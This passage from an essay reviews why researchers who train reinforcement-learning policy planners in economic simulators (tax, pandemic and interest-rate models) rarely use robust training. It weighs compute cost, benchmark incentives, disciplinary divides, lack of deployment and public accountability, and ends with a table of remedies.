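Some researchers do say that slow training and scarce data and computing power are obstacles. *JaxMARL-BC* (Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues, 2026) gives slow training as one of two reasons macroeconomists have been slow to adopt multi-agent reinforcement learning. *EconAI* (2026) describes data and computing power as hard to obtain at the scale of a whole economy. Both papers are discussing learned behaviour in general. On robust training specifically, Zhao and colleagues judged one form of domain randomisation impractical for their tax economy.

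But teams whose planners need little compute skip robust training too. The pandemic planner took a day or two to train. In the comparison of nine central-bank learners, the best learner stored its estimates in a table, so training it across fifty versions of the fitted economy would have taken very little compute. Both projects used a single fitted model.

Better software has also weakened the argument. The simulator of Montagnani and colleagues runs entirely on a graphics processor and trains 500 households in 36 seconds, compared with 7.2 hours for the earlier version. They approximate the training time as

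$$T\approx D\Big(\tau+\frac{W}{P}\Big)$$

where D is the number of steps that must happen one after another, τ is the fixed overhead of each step, W is the number of households in all the economies running side by side, and P is the number of households the processor can handle per second.

This formula suggests that some robust methods should take much less time than others. Domain randomisation can give each of the parallel economies its own parameters, which adds no sequential steps. The processor reaches its capacity when W is around 10,000, enough for 50 economies of 200 households. At the reported speeds, training in all 50 would take about 100 seconds, compared with 30 for a single economy. An adversary that takes turns with the planner increases D instead, and those extra steps can't run in parallel. The estimate for domain randomisation is somewhat optimistic, because a policy may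 need more training to cope with varied economies. The simulator also has no planner yet, only households.

Montagnani and colleagues used the extra speed to train their economy ten times at each of 11 levels of inequality in households' returns on capital. This took two hours instead of an estimated month or more. They were calibrating the model, looking for the levels that best matched real wealth inequality. A robust planner could have trained on all the levels that are plausible given the data. Even the AI Economist's economy is now faster to train. EconoJax, a 2024 rewrite, reportedly trains 100 simulated people in 15 minutes, while the original took several days.

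Robust training again requires a lot of computation when the simulator is built on language models. In *AgentEconomist* (2026), five rounds of experiments with five households take about 20 minutes and 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Both figures grow roughly in proportion to the number of households. A hundred households would therefore need about 10 million tokens, and repeating the experiments in 20 versions of the economy would take 200 million. The amount of computation is a good explanation for why projects like these rarely use robust training, but it doesn't explain why projects with small epidemic or interest-rate models rarely use it.

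### What papers and benchmarks reward

Researchers usually compare planners by the welfare they achieve in the nominal model. If both methods find their exact optimum, a robust policy can't score higher on this test, because the ordinary policy is by definition the best one for that model. Zhao and colleagues' robust tax planner, for instance, did slightly worse than the ordinary one with the original taxpayers. Robust training would look like a mistake in a paper that reported only this test.

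Sensitivity analysis avoids this problem because the team keeps the highest nominal score and can still describe the policy as robust. Trott and colleagues, for example, report both higher welfare and robustness to calibration errors in their abstract. This advantage would explain why so many epidemic studies test for robustness and so few train for it, but this is an inference, because none of these researchers says that publication influenced the choice.

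Work on robustness can also get published, as the algorithms in the *RobustRLlib* library show. Their developers have a set of tests in which a robust policy can outperform others, but policy designers mostly lack one. Rawat notes that benchmarks coordinate research by focusing effort and exposing failures, so the lack of a test can affect a whole field.

*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the most ambitious economic benchmark so far, has 25 example tasks, from pension reform to inflation control. To show what it adds, the paper compares eight platforms on six features: the variety of tasks, whether tasks can combine several policy areas, the kinds of learner supported, the number of individuals, calibration to real data, and the variety of economic roles. The comparison does not include whether a platform tests policies in an economy that differs from the one used in training.

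Mi and colleagues worry about whether policies transfer. They blame the AI Economist's poor transfer on its simplicity, since its simulated people collect wood and stone, and they respond with a more realistic simulator. They also favour realism in *Economic World Model*, where they invite economists to contribute richer models and AI researchers to contribute better ways of learning behaviour. Realism removes some errors, but a richer simulator has more parameters that could be wrong.

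EconGym's modular design would make it fairly easy to add such tests. It offers two types of household, four market structures and two types of bank. For designing optimal taxes, the recommended economy has households that never age, perfectly competitive firms and banks that make no profit. A tester could keep the learned tax policy and replace the households with ones that grow old and retire, or replace the competing firms with a monopoly. The 16 possible combinations, some of which may make little economic sense, differ in their equations as well as their parameter values, like the eleven models that Hinterlang and Tänzer used.

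Wibowo and colleagues provide a template for more systematic tests. Their learner moves around a small grid, looking for a target and avoiding obstacles, and they change one part of the problem at a time. The last column below suggests how a tax benchmark could do the same.

| What changes | In the grid task | In a tax benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The learner starts on the right instead of at the bottom | The economy starts in a recession |
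| How the state changes | Obstacles move instead of staying still | Workers shift income into forms that are taxed less |
| Reward | Moving costs more, and obstacles and the target count for less | A new government gives equality more weight |
| Observation | The learner's view shifts to one side | Income figures arrive a year late |
| Carrying out choices | The program rounds the scores that determine the learner's move | Tax offices apply a new rate late or unevenly |

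Software for robust learning has the opposite gap, because the tasks in *RobustRLlib* include no people who respond to a policy. Anyone who wants to train a robust tax planner would probably have to connect the two kinds of software first. Connecting them is less work than inventing an algorithm but harder to publish.

### Two research cultures

Rawat describes economics as an "inference culture" and reinforcement learning as a "control culture". Economists put most of their effort into working out people's goals and how the economy changes, and the best policy then follows from the model. Reinforcement learning researchers take the goals and the simulator as given and ask how to compute a good policy. They can generate millions of simulated runs, so they worry more about computing time than about whether the data can identify the right model.

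Robust training requires deciding which models the data can't rule out, which is hard even for a specialist, and then training a policy across them. These tasks take different skills, and a team from a field that teaches only one may see the other as somebody else's job.

The second reason Montagnani and colleagues give for slow adoption, a version of the same problem, is that macroeconomists are used to a particular family of equilibrium models and are sceptical of alternatives. The researchers, two of whom work at the Bank of Italy, find this understandable, because those models give the profession a shared reference point, while there are endless ways to depart from perfect rationality. Economists who distrust simulated households that learn are also unlikely to welcome training that adds a learning adversary.

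Rawat also finds limited cross-citation among three groups of macroeconomic researchers: those who use reinforcement learning to solve models, those who use it to imitate human learning, and those who use it to design policy. Hinterlang and Tänzer tested their interest-rate rules in eleven other models in 2021. The later comparison of nine central-bank learners includes no such test, and Rawat says that the two papers appear to have been written without knowledge of each other. A useful practice therefore failed to spread even within research on monetary policy. Rawat's finding doesn't cover citation between policy designers and specialists in robust control, which may well be even more limited.

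Hinterlang, Tänzer, Trott and Zheng all knew about robust methods, as their own papers show. Aldo Glielmo of the Bank of Italy co-wrote both *JaxMARL-BC* and Agrawal and colleagues' work on adversarial policy design. *JaxMARL-BC* suggests future work on other kinds of economy, better learning algorithms and faster calibration, but not on robust training. Separation between disciplines may explain why many teams never consider robust methods, but these researchers had other priorities.

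### A failed simulation costs nothing

One explanation is that no government applies learned policies, so their fragility harms nobody and their designers never find out about it. There is good evidence that governments don't apply them. In October 2026, Montagnani and colleagues wrote that macroeconomic policymakers had not adopted reinforcement learning. Rawat reviews confirmed uses of reinforcement learning outside simulators and finds none in macroeconomic policy, where officials can't experiment cheaply or safely, often can't randomise, and wait a long time for results. Central banks are interested in the method, but publishing research on it is far from letting a learned rule set interest rates. The Bundesbank published Hinterlang and Tänzer's study, and in 2025 the Bank of England published a staff paper on deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model.

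Governments use AI more readily for other tasks than for designing policy. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) distinguishes automating routine decisions from optimising the policy itself. Its examples of actual use include matching identities in New Zealand's immigration system and detecting welfare fraud in the Netherlands, but its example of optimising tax policy is a thought experiment. Greece's border-testing system was an exception, but it learned from real test results and so had no simulator errors to account for.

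Where failure has a price, engineers do pay for caution. Rawat describes BCOOLER, a learned controller for the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. It uses several neural networks to predict the readings that must stay within limits, and considers only actions for which

$$\mu(s,a)+\alpha\,\sigma(s,a)\le u$$

Here μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit. If no action passes, the building's old controller takes over. BCOOLER still saved 9 per cent of the cooling energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other.

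Teams whose systems are in live use can also measure the harm from careless training, while teams that work only in a simulator cannot. YouTube trains its recommendations on records of past ones, with a cap on how much weight a single record can have. When engineers loosened the cap, viewing time fell by 0.5 per cent.

Deployment doesn't necessarily lead to robust training, however. Of the eleven systems in Rawat's summary of field deployments, only Alibaba's bidding for advertisements is labeled "robust-MDP", and the label alone doesn't show that the system plans for the worst case. Companies also protect themselves by giving the learner a narrow task, testing it on a small share of users and keeping the old system as a fallback. The lack of robust training may also be a cause of the lack of deployment, since an official who suspects that a policy works only in its simulator has good reason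 not to use it.

### Explaining a worst case in public

A policy based on the best estimate is easier to defend than one based on an unlikely scenario, because it doesn't look as if anybody chose a scenario. If a ministry keeps schools closed because of a scenario that its own modellers consider 5 per cent likely, the minister will have to explain why that scenario mattered more than the other 95 per cent.

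Mökander and Schroeder argue that optimising policy with AI has a democratic advantage, because somebody must write down the goals and the public can then debate them. An uncertainty set could have the same advantage, because it records in writing the errors the government wants protection against. But they also warn that optimising for one goal pushes out competing political values. Planning for the worst case could similarly neglect some people's fears, since citizens disagree about which disasters are worth paying to avoid.

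Rawat describes a smaller version of this problem at a Chinese hotel chain, where managers would not act on a room allocation they couldn't explain. The learner therefore chose only the average discount, using a rule simple enough to print as a table, and a conventional program worked out the rest. In a trial at five hotels, revenue per available room rose by 11.8 per cent. The AI Economist's tax schedule would be harder to defend than a discount, because its marginal rates were highest on middle incomes. A finance minister would struggle to justify that even without having to explain a worst case as well.

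Some robust methods might make explanations easier. Exact worst-case planning identifies the scenario that determined the policy, such as restrictions that fail 80 per cent of the time, and an official can name and defend that scenario. A neural network trained against five other networks doesn't provide such a clear explanation. Planners at the Inland Empire water agency worked with scenarios they could describe in a sentence, so public agencies can evidently accept some forms of robust planning.

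Accountability therefore explains little about past research, because officials have rarely considered even ordinary planners and so can hardly have discouraged robust ones. The concern is an inference about what would happen if governments started to use learned policies, and it could then become a serious obstacle.

### When is it reasonable to leave it out?

Some studies don't need robust training. When Zheng and colleagues checked their planner against Saez's formula, they needed an economy with one known optimum. Training across many economies would have left them without a known answer to check against. Robust training is also unnecessary in studies that test whether an algorithm can learn at all, or whether one set of negotiating rules leads to more cooperation than another.

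Using a simple policy is a weaker reason to skip robust training. Trott and colleagues used policies with a simple log-linear formula and suggest that simple policies may be easier to explain and more robust. A formula with few coefficients leaves less room for exploiting the simulator's errors, but Hinterlang and Tänzer's shorter linear rules held up worse in other models than their longer ones. Simplicity also makes a robust search easier. For an interest-rate rule with two coefficients, trying every combination of 20 values for each in eleven models takes 4,400 evaluations and doesn't require an adversary.

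A team may also doubt that robust training is worth the effort. Robustness helped only a little in Rawat's savings test, and few studies have measured its benefits in social simulations. That is a fair reason to wait in a first study, but it becomes less convincing as the study's claims come closer to policy advice. Trott and colleagues call their pandemic study a proof of concept, but they also conclude that it shows AI's potential to guide policy and improve welfare in the real world. Readers who take that conclusion seriously will want to know how a robustly trained planner would have performed.

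### What would change the practice?

Each explanation points to a different remedy.

| Explanation | Do researchers state it? | Change it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Yes, mostly about learned behaviour in general | Simulators that run many versions of an economy side by side |
| Publication incentives and tools | No, inferred from benchmarks and reported results | Benchmarks that score welfare in changed economies as well as the nominal one |
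| Separate disciplines | Partly; Rawat describes the divide but not its effect on robust training | Teams in which economists choose the plausible models and others train across them |
| No deployment | The absence is stated, the effect is inferred | Pilots with agencies that would bear the cost of failure |
| Accountability | No, inferred | Scenarios that officials choose and publish before training |
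| Reasonable omission | No, inferred | Claims that apply only to the nominal model |

Incentives seem to be the most important of these reasons, at least for projects whose simulators take little compute to run. They explain why teams test for robustness but don't train for it, and why robust training hasn't spread as computers have become faster. The lack of deployment gives teams even less incentive, because no user complains when a policy turns out to be fragile. The compute required probably mattered more in 2021 than it does now, except for simulators built on language models.

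Changing the benchmarks would also be much easier than persuading a central bank to run a pilot. A platform such as EconGym could report a second score for every planner, measured in economies that the planner's designers hadn't seen. The choice of those economies would matter a great deal, because a benchmark with only mild changes would give researchers little reason to train differently. Zhao and colleagues' robust tax planner, for example, clearly beat the ordinary one in only one of the tests with changed taxpayers.
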